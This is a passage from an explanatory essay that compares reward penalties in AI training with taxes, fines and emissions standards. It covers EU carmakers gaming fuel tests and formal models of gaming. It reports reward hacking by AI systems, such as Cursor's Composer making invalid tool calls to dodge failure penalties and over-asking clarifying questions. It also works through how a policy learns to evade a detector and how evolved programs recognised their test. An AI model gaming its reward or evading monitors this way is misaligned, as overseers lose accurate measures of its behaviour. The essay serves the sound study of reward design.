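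A designer can set a collision penalty in the same way, by choosing an acceptable crash rate without having to put a value on a life. In the earlier driving example, a penalty of 5 made driving worthwhile if the car crashed less than once every 50 kilometres. The break-even distance in that example is always ten times the penalty, so a designer who wants driving to be worthwhile only below one crash every 100,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 10,000.

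### When a limit works better than a price

A regulator could also limit the factory to six units. When the regulator knows everything, a limit and a tax give the same result. Martin Weitzman's article *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard analysis of which works better when the regulator doesn't know what cutting back will cost the firm.

Suppose that on busy days every unit earns the factory $20 more than before, and on slack days $20 less. Both kinds of day are equally common, and the smoke still does $40 of damage per kilogram. With a $40 tax, the factory makes eight units on busy days and four on slack days, which is ideal. A limit of six units is too strict on busy days and too loose on slack days, and wastes $20 each day.

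For straight-line curves, the average advantage of the tax over the limit is

σ²(b − d) / 2b²

Here σ² is the variance of the change in profit per unit, b is how fast the profit on each successive unit falls, and d is how fast the damage from each successive unit rises. In the example these are 400, 10 and 0, which gives $20. The tax is better than the limit when b is larger than d, and worse when b is smaller.

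The limit works best when damage rises abruptly. Suppose the first six kilograms of smoke do no damage, but each further kilogram does $300 of damage because it poisons a well. A limit of six is now ideal every day. A tax of $60 also keeps the factory to six units on busy days, but on slack days the factory makes only two and gives up $160 of profit it could have made without doing damage. A tax of $20 is right for slack days, but on busy days the factory makes ten units and does $1,200 of damage.

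By this reasoning, a price suits an agent's side effects when each unit of harm is about as bad as the last and the benefit of causing it varies between tasks, as with scuffs on a warehouse floor. A limit is better for harms that become dangerous past a threshold, such as draining a battery that also powers the brakes. The threshold penalty described earlier, λ × max(0, M − c), combines the two, and with a large λ it works almost like a limit.

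The constrained training methods in the previous section also combine the two, since they enforce a limit by adjusting a penalty. They usually limit average harm, so the agent can cause more harm on tasks where harm earns more reward and less on others. Tradable pollution permits similarly cap total emissions and let firms decide who emits. But an average limit is unsuitable if a single very harmful episode is unacceptable, because many clean episodes can offset that one in the average.

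### Where the comparison breaks down

A tax doesn't change a firm's aims. The factory's owners seek profit with or without the tax, and if the government repeals it, the factory goes back to ten units. A penalty in training is more like schooling in this respect, because it changes the agent's policy itself. A finished coding agent is no longer penalised when a customer uses it, but it may still avoid whatever the penalty discouraged.

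An agent's good behaviour can last after training without further penalties, which can be an advantage, but the designer then can't rely on a continuing incentive. If the penalty taught the agent to avoid only detectable cheating, the agent may keep cheating undetectably once deployed. It may also behave in ways that no penalty or reward explains. In another essay, Sohl-Dickstein points out that people use trained models in settings where the training objective no longer applies, and that it is unclear whether the models are then optimising any definable objective. Economic predictions about a firm start from the firm's objective, and a trained model may not have one.

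Penalties also differ from taxes in how they change behaviour. A firm can read a new tax law and change its plans before it pays anything. In the training methods described so far, the agent's policy changes only in response to attempts that the algorithm has sampled and scored, so a penalty for an exploit has no effect until the agent tries that exploit.

Taxes also raise revenue. The $240 a day from the factory could compensate the neighbours or fund a cut in another tax. A reward penalty raises no money and compensates no one. The planner in *LOPT* redistributes reward among simulated agents, but this resembles compensation only in form. One benefit of raising no revenue is that the designer gains nothing when the agent incurs a penalty, whereas a government can come to depend on the income from a harmful activity.

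The most important difference for gaming is that a training run can try far more ways to lower a penalty than a taxed factory can. A factory can't rebuild its chimney thousands of times to find the design that gives the lowest reading. A training run that samples eight attempts at each of 64 problems at every step produces 122,880 attempts over 240 steps. If one attempt in 10,000 cheats in a way that the detector misses, the run will produce about a dozen such cheats even before training makes them more common.

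The contrast is less sharp for firms that can search for loopholes on paper. Schneier's *Hacking the Tax Code* compares tax law to software, with bugs that come from drafting mistakes, omissions and unforeseen interactions between rules. An accountant can look for these without building anything, and can sell the same discovery to many clients. But a designer has one advantage over a legislature, which can change the law but can't make taxpayers forget a loophole. The designer can restore a copy of the model saved before it learned to exploit the loophole, change the penalty and start again.

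## What happens when taxed firms and households can manipulate the measure?

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) studied how European carmakers responded to a penalty on a measure they could manipulate. In 2007 the European Commission proposed the EU's first binding limit on carbon dioxide from new cars, which became law in 2009 and took full effect in 2015. Each manufacturer's new cars had to average at most 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight. The fine per car sold began at €5 for the first gram over the limit and rose to €95 for each gram above 134. A manufacturer still at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed about €1,280 on every car. In reward design, this fine would be a penalty above a threshold.

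### Fuel ratings and fuel burned

The penalised measure was a car's rating in a laboratory test. A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers while instruments captured the exhaust. The rules gave manufacturers a lot of freedom in preparing the car, so they could improve its rating without improving the cars that customers bought. According to media and industry accounts, they removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres.

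Reynaert and Sallee measured how much fuel the cars really used with records from a Dutch fuel-card company, which covered 266,616 drivers and about 24 million visits to the pump between 2004 and 2015. Each record listed how much fuel the driver bought and the odometer reading the driver typed in. They divided the fuel by the distance driven since the last visit and compared the result with the official rating. A car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres that actually uses 6 has a gap of 50 per cent.

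The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was roughly 10 per cent for models released up to 2006, then rose to 26 per cent for 2010 models, 37 per cent for 2012 and 53 per cent for 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 per cent of the measured gains since the policy began were false. Valuing carbon dioxide at $40 a tonne, they put the difference between apparent and real savings across Europe at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

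A gap between the laboratory and the road can have causes other than gaming. The test may never have matched Dutch driving, which could explain the early gap of 10 per cent. Most of the drivers had company cars, and may drive differently from other people. These problems would make the gap grow only if the test's fit or the drivers' habits changed over the same years. The gap still grew when the researchers controlled for the car model, fuel type, annual mileage and month of driving. When they also controlled for the car's age, the estimated increase by 2014 was still 34 percentage points.

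Another possible explanation is that people drive less carefully when a car is cheap to run. One reason to doubt this is that employers paid for most of the fuel, so the drivers had little to gain from careful driving in any car. In a 2019 draft, Reynaert and Sallee rejected the explanation for a different reason, that the gap was no larger, and grew no faster, in diesels, which use less fuel. The separate estimates in their online appendix don't support that argument, because by 2014 the gap had grown by 49 points for diesels and by 32 points, still a large increase, for petrol cars.

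The study has no comparison group, because the policy applied to every manufacturer at once. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive, but say they can't think of a plausible alternative explanation. The gap grew for each of the ten brands with the most data, and the spread between car types hardly changed, which fits their interpretation. The limit applied to a manufacturer's average, so lowering any car's rating helped, and a trick that worked on one test car would probably work on the next.

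The fuel-card records served the same purpose as the independent detector in the coding experiment described earlier. Manufacturers had no reason to manipulate the records, because their fines did not depend on them.

In *The welfare impact of emission standards on the EU automobile market*, Reynaert explains that manufacturers responded with both better technology and gaming, so some of the improvement was real. Using sales data up to 2011, Reynaert finds that ratings fell by 14 per cent, but the standard missed its emission target and did not improve welfare overall.

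### Why buyers can gain from gaming

Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market of 2007 to test whether gaming mainly hurt car buyers, who relied on the same ratings. They required each manufacturer to cut its average rating by 5 per cent, then compared honest compliance with gaming that met the whole requirement on paper. In the main simulation, honest manufacturers complied by changing their prices to steer customers towards efficient models.

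Gaming left buyers about €215 per household better off, even if it fooled them completely. They lost €17 because they chose the wrong car, or bought one when they otherwise wouldn't have, but gained €232 because manufacturers no longer had to raise prices to comply. If the policy were removed and the gaming continued, buyers would lose €24, because manufacturers would have no savings on compliance to pass on.

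The result depends on compliance being expensive for buyers. In the main simulation, honest compliance raised the median car price by €1,860. In another version, manufacturers could make cars more efficient for less than buyers would save on fuel, and gaming then cost buyers €375 per household.

These figures also leave out the damage from carbon dioxide. In the main simulation, the average new car used 6.3 per cent more fuel than under honest compliance, which cancelled the required cut. Sales were also higher because cars seemed cheaper to run, so the policy could increase total emissions. Better-informed buyers would gain even more from gaming, so a buyer who found out about it would have no financial reason to complain.

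Manufacturers had strong reasons to join in the gaming. A manufacturer that gamed alone raised its profits by 20 per cent without the policy and 38 per cent with it. A manufacturer that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost 10 per cent of its profits without the policy and 16 per cent with it.

A fuel tax would have been much harder to avoid. Carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, and drivers pay the tax on the fuel they actually use, whatever their car's rating. A rating that understates fuel use could still lead buyers to choose the wrong car, but it wouldn't lower the tax they pay. Reynaert and Sallee see this as a reason to prefer a fuel tax to a standard based on ratings.

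### A small model of abatement and gaming

A simple model, separate from Reynaert and Sallee's estimates, illustrates how gaming affects the best size of a tax. Suppose a firm starts with harm H₀. It can reduce the real harm by an amount a, at a cost of ca²/2, and lower the measurement by a further amount m through gaming, at a cost of km²/2. In both cases, each further reduction costs more than the last because the firm uses the cheapest methods first. Higher values of c and k make real improvement and gaming more expensive, respectively.

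The real harm is H = H₀ − a, but the firm pays a tax t on each unit of the measured harm, M = H₀ − a − m. Its total cost is

t(H₀ − a − m) + ca²/2 + km²/2

The firm keeps improving until the next unit would cost as much as the tax it saves. For real improvement the next unit costs ca, so the firm stops at a = t/c. For gaming it costs km, so the firm stops at m = t/k. The false share of the measured improvement is

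m / (a + m) = c / (c + k)

The tax doesn't appear in this formula. A higher tax increases real improvement and gaming in the same proportion, so it can't raise the share of measured improvement that is real.

Now let each unit of real harm do damage D. If gaming uses up real resources, such as engineers' time, society's net gain from the tax is

Da − ca²/2 − km²/2

Substituting the firm's choices and finding the tax that makes this largest gives

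t* = D × k / (c + k)

Pigou's rule would set the tax at D. When firms and households can manipulate the measure, the best tax is lower than D by the share of the measured improvement that is false. If that share is 65 per cent, the best tax is 0.35D.

For example, let D be $182, c be 26 and k be 14, which gives a false share of 65 per cent.

| | Tax of $182, gaming impossible | Tax of $182, gaming possible | Tax of $63.70, gaming possible |
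|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement, a | 7 | 7 | 2.45 |
| False improvement, m | 0 | 13 | 4.55 |
| Damage avoided | $1,274 | $1,274 | $446 |
| Cost of real improvement | $637 | $637 | $78 |
| Cost of gaming | $0 | $1,183 | $145 |
| Net gain to society | $637 | −$546 | $223 |

At the full tax, the firm does as much good as it would have done without gaming. But in this model, whenever more than half of the measured improvement is false, the firm wastes so much on gaming that society would be better off with no tax.

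The case for a lower tax depends on the cost of gaming being a real loss. Reynaert and Sallee point out that much of this cost may be the risk of a regulatory penalty, which, like a tax, only transfers money. If only a share φ of the gaming cost is a real loss, the best tax becomes Dk/(k + φc). In the example, this is 0.52D when half the cost is real, and the full D when none is. Reynaert and Sallee's reason for easing the policy is different, namely that a tighter standard leads to more gaming and so to worse choices by buyers.

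The result also depends on the assumed cost of gaming. In the model, the first bit of gaming costs almost nothing, so even a tiny tax produces some. Gaming a fuel test probably has a large fixed cost, because someone has to work out how to prepare the test car. If the firm must first spend a fixed amount F, gaming is worthwhile only when t²/2k exceeds F, which means t must exceed √(2kF). With F at $112 in the example, the firm doesn't game until the tax passes $56. A tax of $56 gives society a net gain of about $332, more than any higher tax could give, because the firm would then game.

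Training a model differs from taxing a firm in both respects. A policy that fools a detector needn't use extra resources, so there may be little waste to justify a smaller penalty weight. But a small k also means that almost all the measured improvement is false. If real improvement is 99 times as hard as gaming (c = 99k), the false share is 99 per cent at any penalty weight. The designer then gains more by making gaming harder, which raises k, than by adjusting λ.

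### Large fines and the effort to avoid them

The model so far assumes that the regulator measures every firm. In law enforcement, officials catch only some offenders, and economists have long debated whether very large fines can make up for this.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that when officials catch every offender, the best fine equals the harm, as a corrective tax does. If they catch one offender in ten, a $1,000 fine for $100 of harm has the same expected cost to the offender as a certain fine of $100. If they catch one in a hundred, the fine must be $10,000, but the government needs far fewer inspectors.

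This reasoning, which the economist Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), favours very large fines and very few inspections. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment*, summarise it as saying that the best fine is the largest possible, which is everything the offender owns. A fine only transfers money, so a larger fine deters more people at no cost to society.

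Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added the possibility that offenders spend money to avoid getting caught. He found that fines then need not be as high as possible, because larger fines lead offenders to spend more on avoidance, which is a cost to society.

Avoidance can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a driver speeds on 20 trips a year, with a 10 per cent chance of a $200 fine each time, so the expected fines are $400. A radar detector would cut the chance to 1 per cent, but at $500 a year it isn't worth buying. If the government doubles the fine to $400, the expected fines rise to $800 without the device but are $80 with it, so the driver buys it, for an expected total of $580. The driver is worse off than before the increase, which may persuade some people to stop speeding altogether. But for those who buy the device, the expected fine for one more speeding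 trip has dropped from $20 to $4.

Reward penalties can lose their effect in the same way, as the earlier break-even example with a falling detection rate showed.

Jensen and colleagues apply this idea to cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to charge more than the competitive price. Such firms use encrypted messages and unregistered phones to avoid detection, and members of European cartels have often met in Switzerland. In the model, the firms choose how much to overcharge and how much to spend on lowering the chance of detection. The authorities also run a leniency programme, which reduces the fine for a firm that reports the cartel.

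The cartel lasts only while each member expects to gain more by staying than by reporting. A general increase in fines makes staying less attractive but doesn't change the reduced fine for reporting. The cartel then has to spend more on hiding to keep its members. This makes detection less likely, so a higher overcharge becomes more profitable.

Suppose a price rise would earn each firm in a cartel another $10 million a year. If the authorities catch the cartel, they confiscate that year's illegal profit, and the price rise adds $20 million to each firm's fine. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected gain from the price rise for the year is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or $4 million. With a 10 per cent chance, it is $7 million. A larger general fine can therefore lead to higher prices for customers.

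This result requires a leniency programme generous enough that the temptation to report limits the cartel. Without such a programme, a higher fine always lowers the overcharge in the model, because members are then mainly tempted to undercut each other. That temptation grows with the overcharge, so a cartel facing a higher fine has to lower its prices. The harmful effect is also less likely if firms keep their illegal profits after detection, because a larger overcharge then makes reporting more tempting.

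If the fine rises more steeply with the overcharge while its general level stays the same, the overcharge falls. Jensen and colleagues worry that governments have mostly raised the general level. In the United States, for instance, the guidelines started from 20 per cent of the affected sales, regardless of the overcharge. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't show how often higher fines have backfired.

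The leniency argument doesn't apply directly to a coding agent, which usually has no accomplices who might report it. The distinction between the level and the steepness of a fine does apply, because it matches the difference between a flat and a proportional penalty. A flat deduction for any detected cheat gives the agent a reason to avoid detection, but no reason to choose a minor cheat over a serious one.

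### When gaming does more harm than the original behaviour

Gaming left the harm unchanged in the car example, but it can also increase the harm, as when a household charged for each bag of rubbish dumps some of it. Suppose a town collects rubbish free of charge, burying each bag costs the town $2, and a household puts out ten bags a month. The town then introduces a $2 fee per bag. The household starts recycling three bags' worth, at an effort it values at $1 a bag. It also dumps one bag by the roadside, which takes another $1 of effort and costs the town $10 to clean up.

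| | Free collection | $2 fee, no dumping | $2 fee, one bag dumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags collected | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Cost of burying them | $20 | $14 | $12 |
| Household's effort | $0 | $3 | $4 |
| Clean-up | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Total cost | $20 | $17 | $26 |

The town's records would show a 40 per cent fall in rubbish. Three-quarters of that fall is real, a higher share than the carmakers achieved, but the fee has still made matters worse. Dumping a bag costs $9 more than burying it, while recycling one saves only $1, so each dumped bag cancels the benefit of nine recycled ones. To judge a penalty, a designer therefore needs to know how much harm the gaming does as well as how much of the improvement is false.

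Catching people who dump their rubbish is difficult because they try to do it unseen. A *deposit-refund* scheme avoids this problem by charging households in advance and paying them to dispose of their waste properly. Here, the town would collect a $10 deposit when the household buys goods that will eventually fill a bag. It would return $8 for a bag left out for collection and the full $10 for a bag's worth of recycling. The household then pays $2 for ordinary rubbish, nothing for recycling and $10 for dumping, which is what each costs the town. Dumping no longer saves the household money, and the total cost falls to $17.

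Nobody has to observe the dumping, because the household loses its deposit unless it returns the waste. The scheme measures returned waste, which people want to show, instead of dumping, which they want to hide. People can still game it, for example by bringing in waste from a neighbouring town that charges no deposit, but they have to present that waste to the town's staff, who can inspect it. The repair described earlier works similarly for a coding agent, which can earn the reward only through the original tests.

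### Who pays the tester

Some measurements depend on a tester who has a reason to please the firm. The European fuel tests took place in independent facilities, but the manufacturers funded them. Reynaert and Sallee note that these facilities may have had little incentive to protect the test's integrity.

Suppose a tester makes $10,000 a year in profit from a manufacturer and would lose this client by reporting an unwelcome result. If the regulator discovers one false report in twenty and fines the tester $50,000, the expected fine is $2,500, so a false report is profitable. To deter this, the regulator could raise the fine to more than $200,000. It could also assign testers at random and pay them from a common fund, so that they wouldn't lose business by reporting an unwelcome result. Finally, it could reward accuracy by repeating a sample of the tests and basing part of the testers' pay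 on how well the repeat tests confirm their results.

Even a strict regulator may find it hard to punish gaming once it is widespread. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that European manufacturers felt safer because their competitors were gaming too. American regulators quickly forced Volkswagen's non-compliant cars off the market after catching the company cheating on diesel emissions, but they could hardly have done the same to most of the new cars on sale.

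## When can an optimiser lower the measure without lowering the harm?

A European carmaker could lower a car's fuel rating by building a more efficient engine, or by taping over the seams of the test car. The tape did nothing for the cars that customers drove. In symbols,

M = g(H, Z)

where Z is anything besides the harm that affects the reading, and g is the rule that combines the two. For a detector that reads a coding agent's work, Z might include the length of the code or the wording of its comments. An optimiser games the measure by changing Z so that M falls while H stays the same. Whether it does so depends on six conditions, some of them necessary and others only making gaming more likely.

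### What the policy can influence, and at what cost

The policy needs some influence over Z. A factory whose chimney sensor reads low on windy days can't control the wind, but it can save its dirtiest work for windy days. If it had to run the same way every day, the wind would still make the readings less accurate, but the factory couldn't use it to lower them.

To lower M without lowering the harm, a policy needs influence over Z only if the reading always rises with the harm. If the reading drops at some point as the harm grows, the policy can lower M by doing more harm. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolved programs and simulated creatures, includes a 1997 case in which a researcher named Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The score favoured low mechanical stress, and solutions with near-perfect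 scores appeared almost immediately. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the stored number sometimes rolled over to zero, as a counter with a maximum of 65,535 would record 65,536 as 0. The simulator then scored an extremely violent landing as perfectly gentle.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem, *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. Tests on ordinary landings wouldn't have revealed the simulator's fault, because ordinary landings don't involve such forces.

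The agent must also lose less reward by gaming than it saves in penalties. In the earlier example with λ = 1, a cheat earned 0.1 on average after penalties and honest work earned 0.25. Suppose the agent could disguise each cheat by giving up 0.05 of reward, and the detector then flagged only 40 per cent of cheats instead of 90. A disguised cheat would earn 0.55 on average, so training would favour it over honest work.

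If the disguise reduced the net reward by 0.4, a disguised cheat would earn 0.2. That is still more than an undisguised cheat would earn, but less than honest work would. Gaming therefore replaces real improvement only when it earns a higher net reward. The firm in the previous section's cost model did some of both, because each method became more expensive the more the firm used it.

### Whether training comes across it

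A policy learns only from sampled attempts, so it can learn to game the measure only if training samples the gaming behaviour or something close enough to build on. In the earlier run of 122,880 attempts, a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts has about a 12 per cent chance of appearing.

Once a behaviour has appeared, strong optimisation can make it common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model initially produces three outputs 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the time. Higher reward tends to go with higher quality across the three, but the rare output gets the highest reward for a spurious reason. Training multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and a smaller τ means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

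If the rare output scored 0.2 more than each of the others, its share would rise from 2 to 53 per cent at τ = 0.05, and to 99.8 per cent at τ = 0.02. A detector can therefore look accurate on the original model's outputs but fail after training, because the outputs it misjudges were rare before training and are common afterwards.

### How the measure affects what survives

The measure must also influence which behaviour survives. Otherwise, M might fall by chance, but training wouldn't push it down. Even without a penalty, a designer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest reading has selected for low readings.

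Discarding samples can have a similar effect. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users. Composer uses tools to read files or run commands, for example, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

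Cursor never rewarded the broken calls. It discarded those examples, so they had no direct effect on training. Broken calls probably took the place of genuine attempts at hard tasks because negative rewards discouraged those attempts, while nothing discouraged broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring them well beyond that point. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward before Composer stopped making most of its edits. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar result for a legal model trained on surface features of good answers, with no penalty for abstaining. The model's answers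 became longer, used more citations and jargon, and rarely committed to a conclusion.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch, because people who need working code are more likely to reject flaws that a benchmark doesn't detect. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The reward didn't capture this in the case of the clarifying questions. The post gives no frequency for either exploit.

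### Patterned errors and fixed measures

An optimiser can lower the measure without lowering the harm only if the measure's errors follow a pattern that the policy can affect. If a detector misses one cheat in ten at random, training reinforces the missed cheats, but they have nothing in common, so the detector catches the next batch just as often. If the detector tends to miss cheats in long files, training can lower the detection rate by making long files more common. Simple patterns are easier to learn, and a later section describes experiments in which models learned them.

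Random errors can still mislead a designer who picks the best-scoring of many attempts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, higher scores can accompany lower values of the goal among the top-scoring attempts.

Gaming is also more likely if the measure stays fixed while the policy changes, although a changing measure can be gamed too. In another anecdote from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the researcher Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then started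 rising. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating during the test.

Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those in the normal environment, which helped but didn't stop the rise. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, and one that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Ten independent tests would have reduced this to about one in a thousand. Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test and measuring the behaviour he wanted to prevent. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

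Updating the measure may not be enough if the policy also makes its work harder to judge. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) calls this the *Campbell regime*. In the *Goodhart regime*, the policy shifts effort towards whatever the evaluator checks but doesn't affect the evaluator's ability to check it, and the designer can improve results by checking more. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

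### Gaming and improvement

A measure can also encourage the behaviour its designer wants. Early research on how people respond to automated decisions, such as credit scores, paid little attention to this. *Strategic Classification* (2015), for example, treats people's responses as gaming, meaning gaining an unintended advantage without breaking any rules.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models an evaluator who decides which kinds of effort are valuable but sees only the results. In the main example, a student divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student gains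 most by cheating. If the test and homework count equally, the student gains most by studying, because an hour of it adds 4 marks in total rather than 3.

If cheating and copying each add 5 marks an hour, no weighting works. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and have 12 minutes left over. In general, the teacher can get the student to do nothing but study only if

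a/c + b/d ≥ 1

where an hour of studying adds a marks to the test and b to the homework, an hour of cheating adds c to the test, and an hour of copying adds d to the homework. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 4/5 in the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider scoring rules in which better results never lower the score. They prove that if any such rule can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. For reward design, this implies that neither changing the penalty weights nor using a more complicated formula based on the same measures will help when some mixture of tricks takes less effort than real improvement. Adding a second penalised measure may help if real improvement lowers both measures and each trick lowers only one.

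In their model, the agent knows the scoring rule and responds perfectly to it. A follow-up, *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), studies agents with incomplete information and more general costs.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by cause and effect. In its example, a software company screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, and some applicants contribute more in response. If contributing makes people better engineers, the screening encourages improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores but not their skill. Formally, a scoring rule encourages improvement if people's average true quality is higher after they adapt to the rule than before. Otherwise it encourages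 gaming.

By this definition, the European carbon limit encouraged improvement because cars became somewhat more efficient, even though most of the measured gain was false. The definition shows whether the harm fell, but a designer also needs to know how much the measure overstates the fall.

A measure can correlate with a harm even if changing the measure wouldn't change the harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better only because informative answers are longer. Rewarding length would then produce longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, if cheating solutions tend to be short, a penalty on short code may only make the cheats longer.

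Miller and colleagues show that a measure can encourage improvement even if it has no effect on the quality it stands for. Suppose an employer looks only at certificates, which reflect skill but don't create it. Applicants will practise and become more skilled if that is the easiest way to get a certificate, but they will forge one if forgery is easier.

Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone with a general method for designing scores that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which. Designing such scores is therefore at least as hard as working out the causes. They don't claim the causal question is unanswerable, and a reward designer can often test it by changing a measured feature and seeing whether the harm changes.

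### What the theorem on reward hacking rules out

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk of making the true objective worse. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value.

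The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to policies that choose actions based only on the current state. If a set of such policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The set of all *stochastic* policies, which can choose their actions at random, meets this condition.

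The proof relies on a policy's average reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Some small change in behaviour raises one such sum and lowers another, unless the two sums rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

The theorem still applies after a penalty is added, because R − λM is itself a reward function. It is safe in this strict sense only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or gives them all the same value. Suppose the true objective is the share of problems solved minus 2 times the number of databases deleted per problem, and the patched reward measures both quantities perfectly but sets λ at 1.9. A policy that solves 39 per cent of problems and deletes 0.2 databases per problem has a patched reward of 0.01 and a true value of −0.01. Doing nothing scores 0 on both, so the patched reward ranks this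 policy above doing nothing, while the true objective ranks it below.

The true loss in this example is tiny, and the theorem doesn't distinguish a tiny loss from a catastrophe. It also doesn't show whether restricting the policies would help. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms to clean every time, no change of policy both raises the reward and lowers the true value. The reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, then earns more reward than always cleaning only the kitchen, but has half the true value.

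For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies not all lie along a single line of behaviour. For example, if the policies differ only in how many files they delete (zero, one or two), any non-trivial reward ranks them in one order or its reverse. The result guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may not be one.

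The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open sets. Real neural networks may be different. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't make every small change to its behaviour independently. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a particular proxy is hackable among the policies the model can represent.

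The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find the bad case. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and describe their definition as arguably too strict. Under that definition, a dishwashing reward is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover that policy. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

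*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true objective under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. The patched reward with λ = 1.9 would not be hackable under this definition if the agent could solve every problem without deleting anything, because that policy would score best on both the patched reward and the true objective.

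### Substitution

Substitution, the switch to an exploit that the penalty doesn't cover, can happen even when the detector makes no mistakes. A coding agent penalised for overwriting its tests might write code that works only on those tests, so that M falls to zero while the total harm stays the same. To help, the detector would have to cover both exploits, not just detect overwritten tests more accurately.

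*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, argues that such substitution is a foreseeable result of adding penalties. When a penalty is meant to exclude the best option under some criterion, the next-best option may be the most similar one that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, a system designed to make people happy might give them heroin, and if the designers forbid heroin, it might find another drug with much the same effect.

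The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, so that a near-copy of a blocked option is selected for the same reason as the original. Second, the domain must be too complicated for the designers to be sure they have described every near-copy. Third, the system must lack a complete specification of what the designers value. Noughts and crosses fails the second precondition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is a near-copy of it. Chess fails the third, because a program can identify a win exactly.

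One objection is that a capable system should generalise from a few examples of what people don't want. Arbital replies that a simple word such as "poisonous" covers a complicated set of molecules, and that a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover every dimension that matters. This reply is weaker for a system that has already learned the concept. A judging model that can recognise cheating in general could penalise unlisted exploits. However, the optimiser might then learn to exploit the judging model's errors.

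Anecdotes about digital evolution provide evidence on both sides. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring them on the height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them on the height reached by the block that had started lowest. One creature evolved a heavy head on a long pole, kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted. In another project, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon placed every atom at the same point. After physicists corrected their model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

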